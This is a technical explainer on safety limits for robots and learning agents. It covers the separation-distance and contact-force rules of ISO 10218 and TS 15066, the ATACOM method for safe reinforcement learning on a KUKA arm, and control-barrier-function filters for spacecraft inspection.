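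Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new documents. The formulas for the separation distance are now in a binding annex. The limits on force and pressure kept their 2016 values, but they are in an informative annex, which only gives guidance. The binding text still requires companies to limit contact and to prove it by measuring the forces and pressures.

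The older specification, ISO (2016), is still in print, but ISO has marked it for revision. The new project has a narrower subject, "Biomechanical thresholds and data", and a start date of June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body. The rules are now in ISO 10218, and the pain data behind the contact limits seem likely to get a separate document.

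The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because, as ISO (2025) explains in Part 1, only an application can be collaborative. At a 2016 conference, Roberta Nelson Shea of the arm manufacturer Universal Robots gave the example of a weak, force-limited robot that handles a knife (Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*). A constraint on the arm alone would not address the danger from the knife, so constraints have to cover the tool and the workpiece too.

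### Keeping enough distance to stop

The separation rule adds up everything that can close the gap between the moment a sensor sees the person and the moment the arm stands still:

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$v_h$ is the person's speed towards the arm, and $v_r$ is the arm's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the reaction time before the arm starts to brake, and $T_s$ is the time it takes to stop once braking starts. $B$ is the distance the arm travels while braking, which is $v_r T_s/2$ if it brakes steadily. The last three terms are margins. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

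The sum is like a car's following distance, but a person can walk towards the arm, which makes the required gap longer. Designers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s if the person's speed isn't measured. The table leaves out the margins and uses a reaction time of 0.1 s. The arm takes 0.3 s to stop from 1 m/s.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s, same stopping time | Arm at 0.25 m/s, same braking rate |
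|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 64.0 cm | 64.0 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Arm's travel before braking | 10.0 cm | 2.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Arm's travel while braking | 15.0 cm | 3.8 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Total | 89.0 cm | 70.3 cm | 31.4 cm |

The person's approach makes up most of the distance in every column. Slowing the arm to a quarter of its speed shortens the distance by only 19 cm if the arm still takes 0.3 s to stop, but by 58 cm if it also stops sooner, mainly because the person then has less time to walk. An engineer who wants a shorter distance should therefore look first at the reaction and stopping times.

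A controller needs the rule the other way round, as the highest speed allowed at the present distance $d$. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this version for an arm that brakes at a constant rate $a$, with all the margins combined into one, $C$:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

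Their settings are 1.6 m/s for the person, 0.15 s for the reaction time, 2.5 m/s² for braking and 0.25 m for the margin. These give the following limits:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.31 m/s |
| 0.49 m or less | 0 |

This is an instantaneous constraint on the arm's speed, and the limit drops as the person comes closer. It can greatly reduce output. Parma and colleagues used recordings of people's movements to simulate a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds. Under the standard rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. The rule sets the limit as if the person will keep walking straight at the arm, so the arm stops even for people who are about to turn away or slow down.

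Parma and colleagues use the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between the arm and the person, and enforce it with a safety filter built on a control barrier function. One version of the filter completed 994 laps but let the arm swing far off its path, where it could hit fixed equipment or confuse the worker. A second version can slow the arm and must keep it within a band around the path. Its average path error was 63% lower than the first version's in simulation and about half as large on a real arm. If no action satisfies all the limits, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

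The gain depends on the filter's prediction of the person's motion, which assumes that their acceleration stays constant until the arm has stopped. The filter relies on the margin to absorb sudden changes. People in a recording also can't react to the arm, whereas a worker might step back if it swerves or lean in to see what it is doing.

### From pain measurements to a speed limit

The contact rule distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the arm bumps a body part that can move away. In quasi-static contact, as ISO/TS 15066 defines it, the arm can clamp the body part against something else. People tolerate more force in a brief bump than in a clamp.

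Researchers derived the limits from tests that caused volunteers slight pain. A University of Mainz study tested 100 people at 29 places on the body to find when pain begins, according to Control Design, and TS 15066 cites the study's final report of December 2014. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, describes a later series of tests on more than 100 people between 2015 and 2019. These tests used a pendulum for impacts and an algometer, which presses a probe against the body and measures the load, for pinching. The institute used the results to calculate pressure and force limits for all 29 places and both kinds of contact.

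Each part of the body needs both a force limit and a pressure limit because a sharp edge hurts at a force that a flat surface can apply harmlessly. According to the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV, 2019), the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, up to the force limit. If the limits are 200 N/cm² and 140 N, an edge that touches 0.2 cm² of skin may press with at most 40 N, and the full 140 N is allowed only if the contact area is at least 0.7 cm². The 2025 standard therefore lists rounded edges, larger surfaces and soft coverings as ways to reduce the risk.

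An arm's controller can't directly choose the force of an impact, but it can choose the speed. TS 15066 links the two with a simple model in which the arm and the body part are two masses with a spring between them. Let $m_R$ be the arm's effective mass, $m_H$ the mass of the body part and $k$ the stiffness of the tissue. At impact speed $v$, the energy available to compress the tissue is $\tfrac12 \mu v^2$, where $1/\mu = 1/m_R + 1/m_H$. A spring compressed to a force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force at or below $F_{\max}$:

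$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

The next table applies this to an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg. The body values are illustrative.

| Contact | Mass of body part | Stiffness | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
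| Hand, trapped against a table | cannot move | 75 N/mm | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |

The arm must move less than half as fast when it could hit a person's chest as when it could hit a free hand, even though the chest is softer, because the torso is too heavy to be knocked aside as a hand is. Doubling the arm's effective mass barely changes the limit for the free hand (1.34 m/s) but lowers the limit for the chest to 0.48 m/s. Trapping the hand cuts its limit by almost 90%, so the layout of the workbench can matter more than the choice of arm.

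An arm that can use both rules may move at the higher of the two speeds they allow. With the chest limit of 0.63 m/s and the settings of Parma and colleagues, the separation rule allows the higher speed at distances beyond about 1.07 m, and the contact rule does at shorter distances. This works only where the arm can't trap a hand or strike a part of the body more sensitive than the chest. The 2025 standard requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face and head.

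### What is disputed about the contact limits

TS 15066 warned in 2016 that its force values would probably change in future editions. Pain thresholds vary from person to person, so a robot that pressed with force at the typical person's threshold would hurt about half the people it touched. Pain tests can't determine what share of people the limit should protect, so someone has to decide.

The division into two kinds of contact is also coarse. A blow can press someone's arm against a wall for an instant and then release it, which is neither a free bump nor a lasting clamp. The two-mass model also leaves out the push from the robot's motors, an omission that matters most when the body part can't escape. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022), by engineers at the robot manufacturer ABB, extends the model to estimate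 clamping forces and the speeds they permit.

Even a correct limit is hard to check, because companies test robot arms on measuring devices whose springs don't always match the stiffness of the body part they stand in for. IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, publishes a table for converting the readings. Hartmann and colleagues expect the compulsory measurements to raise engineering costs even for simple applications. They suggest that simulation could first find the points most likely to exceed the limits and later replace many physical tests. For fast work, they think keeping a distance between arm and person will often remain the better choice.

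### Keeping a learning agent within the limits

Both rules must hold at every moment, including while an agent is still learning and tries actions at random. A Lagrange multiplier can't ensure this, because it reacts to violations after they happen. A safety filter can correct each unsafe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, ATACOM ("Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold"), which redefines the actions so that every action the agent can choose keeps the arm within its limits.

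Suppose the tool on an arm must not cross a wall. The constraint is $k(s) \le 0$, where $s$ is the state and $k$ is minus the distance to the wall. ATACOM adds a variable $\mu$ for the room that remains and turns the inequality into an equation:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

All pairs of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. Any motion along this surface keeps the equation true, just as a point that always moves tangentially to a sphere stays on the sphere (Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021)). The agent chooses how far to move in each tangent direction, and ATACOM converts its choice into commands for the joints.

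The remaining room $\mu$ can change only at a rate proportional to a function $\alpha(\mu)$, which is zero when $\mu$ is zero. The same action therefore has less effect as the tool nears the wall. For a tool that moves along a single line, the share of the action that takes effect is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 10\mu$ and $\mu$ in metres, this share is 98% at a distance of 50 cm, 71% at 10 cm and 10% at 1 cm. The agent can explore freely because even its largest action moves the tool only slowly near the wall.

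The controller also compensates for movement that would use up the room without any action by the agent, such as a person walking closer, and pulls the arm back if it has already crossed a limit. The method needs a model of how the arm moves and constraint functions that vary smoothly. The arm must also never reach more limits at once than it has independent controls.

The designer chooses how quickly the effect of an action fades. In a simulated task with one fixed obstacle, Liu and colleagues trained agents 25 times with each of several versions of $\alpha$, and none hit the obstacle. With the most cautious version, the agent didn't reach its target in the time allowed. Versions in which the effect fades only close to the limit perform better, but they need a controller that updates more often.

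### Air hockey on a real arm

The main experiment used a seven-joint KUKA arm that had to shoot an air-hockey puck into a goal. The arm had to satisfy 21 constraints: 14 on the joint angles, two on the height of the tool, three to keep the tool off the table's edges and two to keep the elbow and shoulder clear of the table. Liu and colleagues first trained the agent in simulation, where it scored on 87% of shots. On the real table it scored on 12%, because the puck and the joints behaved slightly differently than in simulation.

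The agent then kept learning on the real arm for 3,000 shots, which took about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. After the first 500 shots, the agent played worse than at the start because its estimates from the simulation didn't fit the real table. By the end, it scored on 71% of shots, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. The planner hit the puck harder, at an average of 1.23 m/s compared with the agent's 0.97 m/s. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

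In simulation, with an accurate model of the arm, the agent broke at least one constraint in 0.1% of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the controller's update rate of 50 times a second and to small errors in following its commands. The tangent argument is exact only if the direction of motion changes continuously. A digital controller chooses a direction and keeps it until the next update, so the arm moves in short straight lines and drifts off a curved limit.

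Suppose a tool must stay within 1 m of a fixed point and moves along this boundary at 1 m/s. At 50 updates a second, each step is 2 cm long and takes the tool another 0.2 mm outside the boundary. Without correction, the tool would be 1 cm outside after one second. At 500 updates a second, it would be 1 mm outside. According to an explanation on Robohub by the method's developers, faster updates can make the violation as small as desired but never zero. A designer can allow for this violation by setting the limit slightly inside the true one.

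An inaccurate model of the arm can cause larger violations. When the model overestimated how fast the joints could move, ATACOM issued commands that the arm couldn't follow, and violations became more frequent. Underestimating the speed generally led to fewer violations but weaker play. A low estimate is therefore safer when the true maximum speed is uncertain.

The air-hockey test involved no people, who are harder to avoid than table edges. Liu and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments ATACOM let a TIAGo robot avoid collisions with a person in a shared workspace while it held a cup upright. To test the method with moving obstacles, they simulated a robot that had to reach a target among them. The table shows how often the robot arrived in time without a collision when ten obstacles moved in fixed patterns.

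| Top speed of the obstacles, relative to the robot's | Exact speeds known | Speeds estimated from positions | Speeds ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Liu and colleagues explain that the controller can't fully compensate for obstacles that are faster than the robot, and that several obstacles together can leave it with no safe action. A person moving at 1.6 m/s is much faster than an arm that has slowed to 0.25 m/s. Robohub compares the problem to a group of predators trapping an animal that dodges each of them correctly. ATACOM plans one step ahead, so it doesn't ensure that a safe action will still exist later. The separation rule covers a longer period because it includes the whole stopping distance, and a designer could use it as the constraint function.

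A factory arm would need more than ATACOM. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition sets minimum reliability levels for safety functions and requires protection against unauthorised changes to their settings. The air-hockey results don't demonstrate that reliability. A separate certified function that the learning agent couldn't alter would still have to monitor speed and distance. ATACOM would keep the agent from triggering it too often.

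### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An arm bolted to the floor can fall back on braking and staying still. A walking robot may not have that option, because if it loses power in mid-step, it can fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The top of a uniform rigid pole 1.7 m tall that tips over from its base hits the floor at about 7 m/s, several times faster than any of the contact speeds calculated above. The separation distance would also have to include the robot's height, because it could fall in any direction.

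Instead of cutting the power, the robot can keep balancing, step away or sit down, but each of these needs power, working sensors and software that is still in control. The fallback controller then becomes a complex system that can itself fail, and its designers have to show that it works even when the fault that triggered it has damaged part of the robot.

Existing standards leave this case out. An IEEE (2025) report on humanoid robots finds that most are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. ISO (2025) excludes the hazards created when a robot arm moves around on a mobile platform. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Companies were already using self-balancing machines when BSI described the gap.

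ISO says the standard it is now writing, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that must actively balance and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs, wheels or both. It had reached committee draft by June 2026. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The draft excludes homes and places open to the public. A second part, on installing the robots in workplaces, is to follow.

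## A spacecraft with limits on distance, speed, fuel and temperature

Cutting the power is also unsafe for a spacecraft flying close to another one. With its thrusters off, it keeps drifting and may collide. The craft carries a fixed amount of fuel, and its parts can overheat if one side faces the Sun for too long. An agent flying the craft has to respect all these limits at once with the same few small thrusters.

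In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) study a task in which several small satellites, the inspectors, fly around a passive one, the target, and examine it with a sensor. Each inspector has a mass of 12 kg and can produce up to 1 newton of thrust along each of three axes. The target orbits the Earth every 102 minutes.

The researchers measure positions from the target. The $x$ axis points away from the Earth, $y$ points along the orbit, and $z$ is at right angles to both. An inspector then moves according to the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, the standard approximation for two objects in nearby orbits:

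$$\ddot x = 3n^2x + 2n\dot y + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot y = -2n\dot x + \frac{F_y}{m}, \qquad \ddot z = -n^2 z + \frac{F_z}{m}$$

$F$ is the thrust, $m$ is the inspector's mass, and $n$ is the target's orbital rate, 0.001027 radians per second. Within 1 km of the target and at speeds up to 1 m/s along each axis, the terms with $n$ add at most about 0.005 m/s² of acceleration, compared with 0.083 m/s² from one thruster. Over several minutes, though, these terms bend the path of a drifting craft considerably.

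### The limits on an inspection flight

The table gives the main requirements, with $p$ for an inspector's position and $v$ for its velocity.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| An inspector must not hit the target | $\lVert p\rVert \ge 10$ m |
| Two inspectors must not hit each other | $\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert \ge 10$ m |
| An inspector must fly more slowly the closer it is to the target | $\lVert v\rVert \le 0.2\text{ m/s} + 2n\lVert p\rVert$ |
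| Its sensor must not point within 30° of the Sun | $\theta \ge 30°$ |
| It must stay within range of the target | $\lVert p\rVert \le 1{,}000$ m |
| If its thrusters fail, it must not drift into the target in the next 500 s | $\min_{0\le\tau\le 500}\lVert p(t+\tau)\rVert \ge 10$ m |
| It must not exceed 1 m/s along any axis | $\lvert\dot x\rvert,\ \lvert\dot y\rvert,\ \lvert\dot z\rvert \le 1$ m/s |
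| It must not use more than its fuel budget | $\int \frac{\lvert F_x\rvert+\lvert F_y\rvert+\lvert F_z\rvert}{m}\,dt \le 20$ m/s |

The 10 m in the collision limits is the sum of two 5 m safety radii. The Sun and drift rules also have versions for pairs of inspectors, which brings the total to twelve formulas.

The Sun rule restricts where an inspector can fly, because the model assumes that its sensor always points at the target. On the far side of the target from the Sun, the sensor would point straight at the Sun, so the inspector has to stay out of a cone-shaped region there. Seen from the target, the Sun goes round once per orbit, and the cone turns with it. The cone moves at about 0.1 m/s at a distance of 100 m from the target, so an inspector hovering in the plane of the orbit eventually has to move to avoid it.

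The drift rule depends on the path the inspector would follow without power. Suppose an inspector 100 m ahead of the target is flying straight at it at 0.41 m/s when it loses power. By the equations above, its path bends enough to pass about 24 m from the target's centre, so the rule allows this approach. From 30 m away, at the 0.26 m/s that the speed rule permits there, the path has less time to bend and the inspector would drift into the target, so the drift rule forbids this approach even while the thrusters are working.

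### Allowed states and safe states

An inspector 12 m from the target's centre is 2 m outside collision range, so it satisfies the separation formula. But if it is approaching at 1 m/s, it needs more than 6 m to stop and will hit the target whatever the agent does next. Dunlap and colleagues therefore call a state "allowed" if it satisfies all the formulas now, and "safe" if the craft's thrusters can also keep it satisfying them from then on.

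To find the safe states for the separation rule, let $v_c$ be the closing speed, the part of the velocity that points at the target. Like a car, an inspector that brakes at a steady rate $a_{\max}$ covers $v_c^2/2a_{\max}$ before it stops. This distance must fit into the room that remains:

$$\frac{v_c^2}{2a_{\max}} \le \lVert p\rVert - 10 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad h = \sqrt{2a_{\max}\big(\lVert p\rVert - 10\big)} - v_c \ge 0$$

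The function $h$ is the safety margin, expressed as a speed. It is positive when the inspector could approach faster and still stop in time, and zero when it must start braking immediately. To get $a_{\max}$, the researchers start with the thruster's 0.083 m/s² and subtract the largest acceleration that orbital motion could add against the braking, which leaves 0.078 m/s². When two inspectors approach each other, both can brake, so the 2 under the root becomes a 4.

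The next table compares the braking rule with the rule that ties speed to distance.

| Distance from the target's centre | Highest closing speed by braking alone | Highest speed under the distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 20 m | 1.25 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| 50 m | 2.5 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 100 m | 3.7 m/s | 0.41 m/s |

At 100 m, an inspector that keeps to the distance rule could stop in about 1 m, although it has 90 m of room. The rule is much stricter than braking requires because a slow approach also limits the damage if the thrusters fail and gives the sensor time to examine the target. The braking calculation assumes that the thrusters work. With these numbers, the braking rule is stricter than the distance rule only in the last 31 cm before collision range.

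The distance rule doesn't need a separate version that accounts for braking, provided the thrusters can always slow the inspector as fast as the speed limit falls. Dunlap and colleagues check this for the worst combination of position and speed. With their values, the required acceleration is about 0.008 m/s², a tenth of what a thruster provides.

### How a control barrier function corrects a command

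The researchers enforce these limits with a safety filter, so the agent itself can be any program at all. Each limit has a margin $h$ that must stay at or above zero. The filter could wait until a margin reaches zero and then forbid any further decrease, but that would mean abrupt corrections at the boundary. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the permitted rate falls as the margin gets smaller:

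$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the thrust and $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. Far from the limit, the condition permits almost any thrust. At the limit, the margin cannot shrink, so a craft that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

Each time the agent proposes a thrust $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter calculates every margin and how thrust would change it. It then solves a small optimisation problem:

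$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h_i(x)\big)\ \text{ for every limit } i$$

Of the thrusts that meet all the conditions and that the thrusters can deliver, the solution is the one closest to the agent's proposal. Each condition is linear in the thrust, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem computers solve quickly.

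An inspector 100 m from the target and flying straight at it shows how this works. The distance rule's margin is $h = 0.405 - v_c$. Leaving out the small orbital terms, the margin shrinks for two reasons: the limit itself falls as the inspector gets closer, and any forward thrust raises the speed. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, an invented setting, the condition becomes

$$\text{forward acceleration} \le 0.5\,h - 2n\,v_c$$

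Suppose the agent keeps demanding full forward thrust.

| Closing speed | Margin | Agent's command | Thrust after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 0.305 m/s | 1 N forward | 1 N forward |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.105 m/s | 1 N forward | 0.63 N forward |
| 0.39 m/s | 0.015 m/s | 1 N forward | 0.08 N forward |
| 0.405 m/s | 0 | 1 N forward | 0.01 N backward |

At the limit, the filter brakes very gently, just enough for the speed to fall at the same rate as the permitted speed. Sideways thrust has no effect on this margin, so the filter leaves it as the agent commanded. A larger factor in $\alpha$ would let the agent accelerate freely for longer but make the later corrections sharper.

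### Why fuel needs a different mechanism

Engineers measure a spacecraft's fuel by the total change in speed it can produce, which here is limited to 20 m/s. Full thrust on all three axes uses 3 × 0.083 = 0.25 m/s every second, so the budget lasts 80 seconds. Fuel use is cumulative, so the inspector cannot restore its fuel margin, whereas the other limits apply to its present state and it can regain margin by slowing down or moving away.

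In principle, the fuel limit fits the same form. Its margin is the remaining fuel, which decreases at a rate equal to the total thrust, so the barrier condition would cap total thrust at a level that falls to zero as the fuel runs out. In the invented setting above, with 0.1 m/s of fuel left, the three thrusters together could provide at most 0.05 m/s². The braking rule relies on 0.078 m/s², so the filter could be required to brake harder than the fuel limit allows. For this reason, Dunlap and colleagues leave fuel out of the optimisation.

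Their solution is a fallback controller that flies the inspector to a parking orbit, a closed ellipse around the target that needs no thrust. An inspector is on such a path when

$$\dot y = -2n\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot x = \tfrac{n}{2}\,y$$

Parking takes little fuel. An inspector at rest 100 m above the target needs to gain a sideways speed of only about 0.2 m/s, which uses 1% of the fuel budget. A second, simpler filter repeatedly predicts the fuel needed to reach the nearest parking orbit. As soon as the prediction would exceed the budget, the filter permanently takes control from the agent.

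The researchers tested this with one inspector and a controller designed to waste fuel. The filter switched before the inspector reached the fuel limit, and the inspector stopped using fuel once it had parked. However, a parking orbit guarantees only separation from the target, so the inspector may break some of the other limits there. Because the test used a single craft, it also couldn't show whether several parked inspectors would avoid one another.

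### Five inspectors with conflicting limits

With several inspectors, engineers can organise the filter in two ways. Under central control, one filter receives all the commands and sets the thrust of every craft. Under separate control, each inspector operates independently with its own filter, which receives the positions and speeds of the others but not their commands.

Dunlap and colleagues simulated five inspectors 2,000 times, for 500 seconds each time, from random starting states that broke no limit. They counted a run as a failure if any inspector broke a limit or the filter found no thrust that met all the conditions.

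| Filter | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Central control | 100% |
| Separate control | 90.95% |
| Separate control, without the Sun rule for pairs | 100% |

All 181 failures came from the Sun rule for pairs of inspectors. Under this rule, an inspector must be able to turn its sensor towards any other inspector without pointing it into the Sun. The formula assumes that each craft can accelerate away from a forbidden alignment at the full rate. But an inspector avoiding alignments with two others at once may need thrust in two directions. The separate filters have no information about this conflict, so one can depend on an evasive move that another craft cannot make. A central filter includes all the conditions in one calculation and finds a combination of thrusts that satisfies them all.

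The researchers suggest adjusting $\alpha$ or relaxing the pair rule when necessary. Dropping the pair rule would do little harm in this task, where every inspector looks only at the target.

The perfect score under central control is weaker evidence than it looks. No agent gave any commands in these runs, so the filter only had to correct the natural drift, and each run lasted only 500 seconds, about a twelfth of an orbit. Having no failures in 2,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.15%. A harder test used a controller that first drove all five inspectors at the target and then tried to send them out of range. Both kinds of filter kept the inspectors within every limit for the full 3,000 seconds, but the researchers describe only one such run for each.

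### Temperature, battery charge and a learning agent

The 2023 model leaves out the direction in which an inspector is facing. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, add it, and with it two limits that depend on the Sun. One side of the inspector must stay at or below 10 °C, and the battery must hold at least 1 kilojoule:

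$$\dot T = \frac{q_{\text{Sun}} + q_{\text{reflected}} + q_{\text{Earth}} - \sigma\varepsilon A T^4}{m_s c}, \quad T \le 10\ °\text{C} \qquad\qquad \dot E = P_{\text{solar}} - 15\text{ W}, \quad E \ge 1\text{ kJ}$$

The side gains heat from direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth and heat emitted by the Earth. It radiates heat into space at a rate of $\varepsilon \sigma A T^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is its emissivity, $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, $A$ is its area and $T$ is its temperature in kelvins. Dividing the net heat gain by the product of the side's mass $m_s$ and specific heat $c$ gives the rate at which its temperature rises.

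With the study's values, a side that faces the Sun squarely absorbs 5.3 W. At 5 °C it radiates only 0.6 W, so it warms by 1 °C in a little over six minutes. Turned away from both Sun and Earth, it takes about 49 minutes to cool by 1 °C. An inspector that has reached its temperature limit is therefore unlikely to cool much below it during the task, which takes about 50 minutes. The battery limit is more urgent, because the battery starts with 5 to 7 kJ and drops to 1 kJ within about four to seven minutes when the solar panels are turned away.

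Commands don't directly change either of the limited quantities, a difficulty that also arises in cooling servers. A torque changes the inspector's rate of spin, the spin changes which way the side faces, and that direction changes the heat flow and, in turn, the temperature. An ordinary barrier condition can't constrain the torque because the torque doesn't appear in it. The researchers use a high-order version, which treats the barrier condition as a new margin and limits how fast that margin may shrink, repeating this step until the torque appears. They also tighten the temperature limit by up to about 0.1 °C when the side faces the Sun and the Earth, which removes the need for one repetition.

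Some of the limits can conflict. The solar panels are on the same face as the sensor, so the inspector has to turn that face towards the Sun to charge the battery, but the Sun rule, now with a safety buffer, keeps the sensor at least 40° away from the Sun. The filter must still produce a command when limits conflict, so the researchers let it relax every limit except separation from the target. The relaxed limits in effect become penalties, because any shortfall adds its square, multiplied by a trillion, to the quantity the filter minimises.

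The study then used reinforcement learning to train twenty agents, ten with the filter and ten without it, to inspect 95% of the target's surface, weighted by importance. The agents chose an action every 10 seconds, but the filter corrected their actions every second because its mathematics, like ATACOM's, assumes continuous control. Each agent then flew the same 100 test cases, using the filter only if it had trained with it.

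| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target inspected | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Time taken | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Fuel used | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Time steps that broke any limit | 4.74% | 0.22% |
| Time steps that broke the distance-dependent speed limit | 4.24% | 0.001% |
| Time steps that broke the drift rule | 0.99% | 0 |
| Time steps that broke the Sun rule | 0.50% | 0 |
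| Time steps that broke the separation rule | 0.14% | 0 |
| Time steps that broke the temperature limit | 0 | 0.007% |

The filter removed about 95% of the violations but increased fuel use by 46% and time by 8%. This study had no fuel limit, only a small penalty in the reward. The extra 5 m/s would have used a quarter of the 2023 budget of 20 m/s. A filter that enforces the other limits can therefore bring the spacecraft closer to its fuel limit.

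Nearly all of the unfiltered agents' violations were of the distance-dependent speed limit, which slows an inspector without helping it finish the task. The filtered agents still broke limits when two or more conflicted and the filter relaxed one. Most of these violations were of the speed limits along single axes, which the unfiltered agents never broke. Dunlap and colleagues think operators would probably accept these violations, and they suggest changing the weights where operators wouldn't. Neither group broke the battery limit, and the unfiltered agents never broke the temperature limit, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the filter protects a craft that is about to overheat.

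The filter also helped the agents learn. Early in training, unfiltered agents crashed, flew out of range or ran out of power, which ended the run before they had inspected much. Filtered agents lasted long enough to inspect almost the whole target from the start of training. The study doesn't show whether the filtered agents learned to act safely on their own, because they never flew without the filter.

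A follow-up paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs, 2024), trains several inspectors to share the work. It moves the solar panels to the face opposite the sensor, so an inspector can charge its battery while the sensor looks away from the Sun. It also drops the Sun rule for pairs, which caused all the failures in 2023, and the two collision limits are now the only ones that cannot be relaxed. Groups of three or more completed every inspection, while a lone inspector completed about 90% at best.

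### Safe drifting as protection against an empty tank

The filters described so far assume that thrusters can fire at any moment, but many spacecraft make a short burn and then drift. *Autonomous Satellite Inspection in Low Earth Orbit with Optimization-Based Safety Guarantees* (Stephenson, Huterer Prats and Schaub, 2025) presents a filter for such spacecraft. Before each burn, the filter looks for the smallest change to the agent's command that would make the following drift safe.

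The 2023 drift rule covers only the next 500 seconds, but this filter covers an unlimited time. This is possible because only one term in the solution of the orbital equations keeps growing, and it moves the craft forwards or backwards along the orbit. If that term is zero, the path repeats every orbit, so checking one orbit is enough. Otherwise, the filter checks the path up to a chosen time and requires that by then the craft is clear of the target and moving steadily further away. An added safety distance allows for air drag and other effects that the equations leave out.

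Stephenson and colleagues simulated 1,000 inspections, each with a fuel budget of 10 m/s.

| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed inspections | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Collisions | 0.2% | 0 |
| Ran out of fuel | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Average fuel used | 2.8 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| Average duration | 3.2 orbits | 2.9 orbits |

The filter changed only 5.6% of the burns, usually by very little. It slightly reduced fuel use, whereas the 2024 filter increased it. Stephenson and colleagues report using 10% to 20% as much fuel as an earlier study with continuous thrust, which took about 0.6 orbits instead of 2.9. Much of that saving comes from drifting itself.

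This filter doesn't enforce the fuel budget, and a few runs still used it up. But if drifting without thrust is always safe, however long it lasts, running out of fuel ends the mission without putting the target at risk. The craft then doesn't need to save fuel to reach a parking orbit.

### Tests on quadrotors and in orbit

All the results above come from simulations in which the filter receives the craft's exact position and speed. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested a filter with real measurements. They flew small four-rotor drones in a cage along spacecraft paths scaled down so that 1.5 cm represented 1 m. In one experiment, a controller steered straight for the centre of the target. The filter prevented a complete failure and held the craft near the 10 m boundary, but the craft went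 slightly inside because of measurement noise and imperfect tracking. The researchers suggest using robust barrier functions, which allow for such disturbances.

An agent that had trained without the filter used 10 m/s less fuel when the filter was added, but it no longer inspected every point. A filter's effect on fuel use evidently depends on the agent and on which limits the agent reaches most often.

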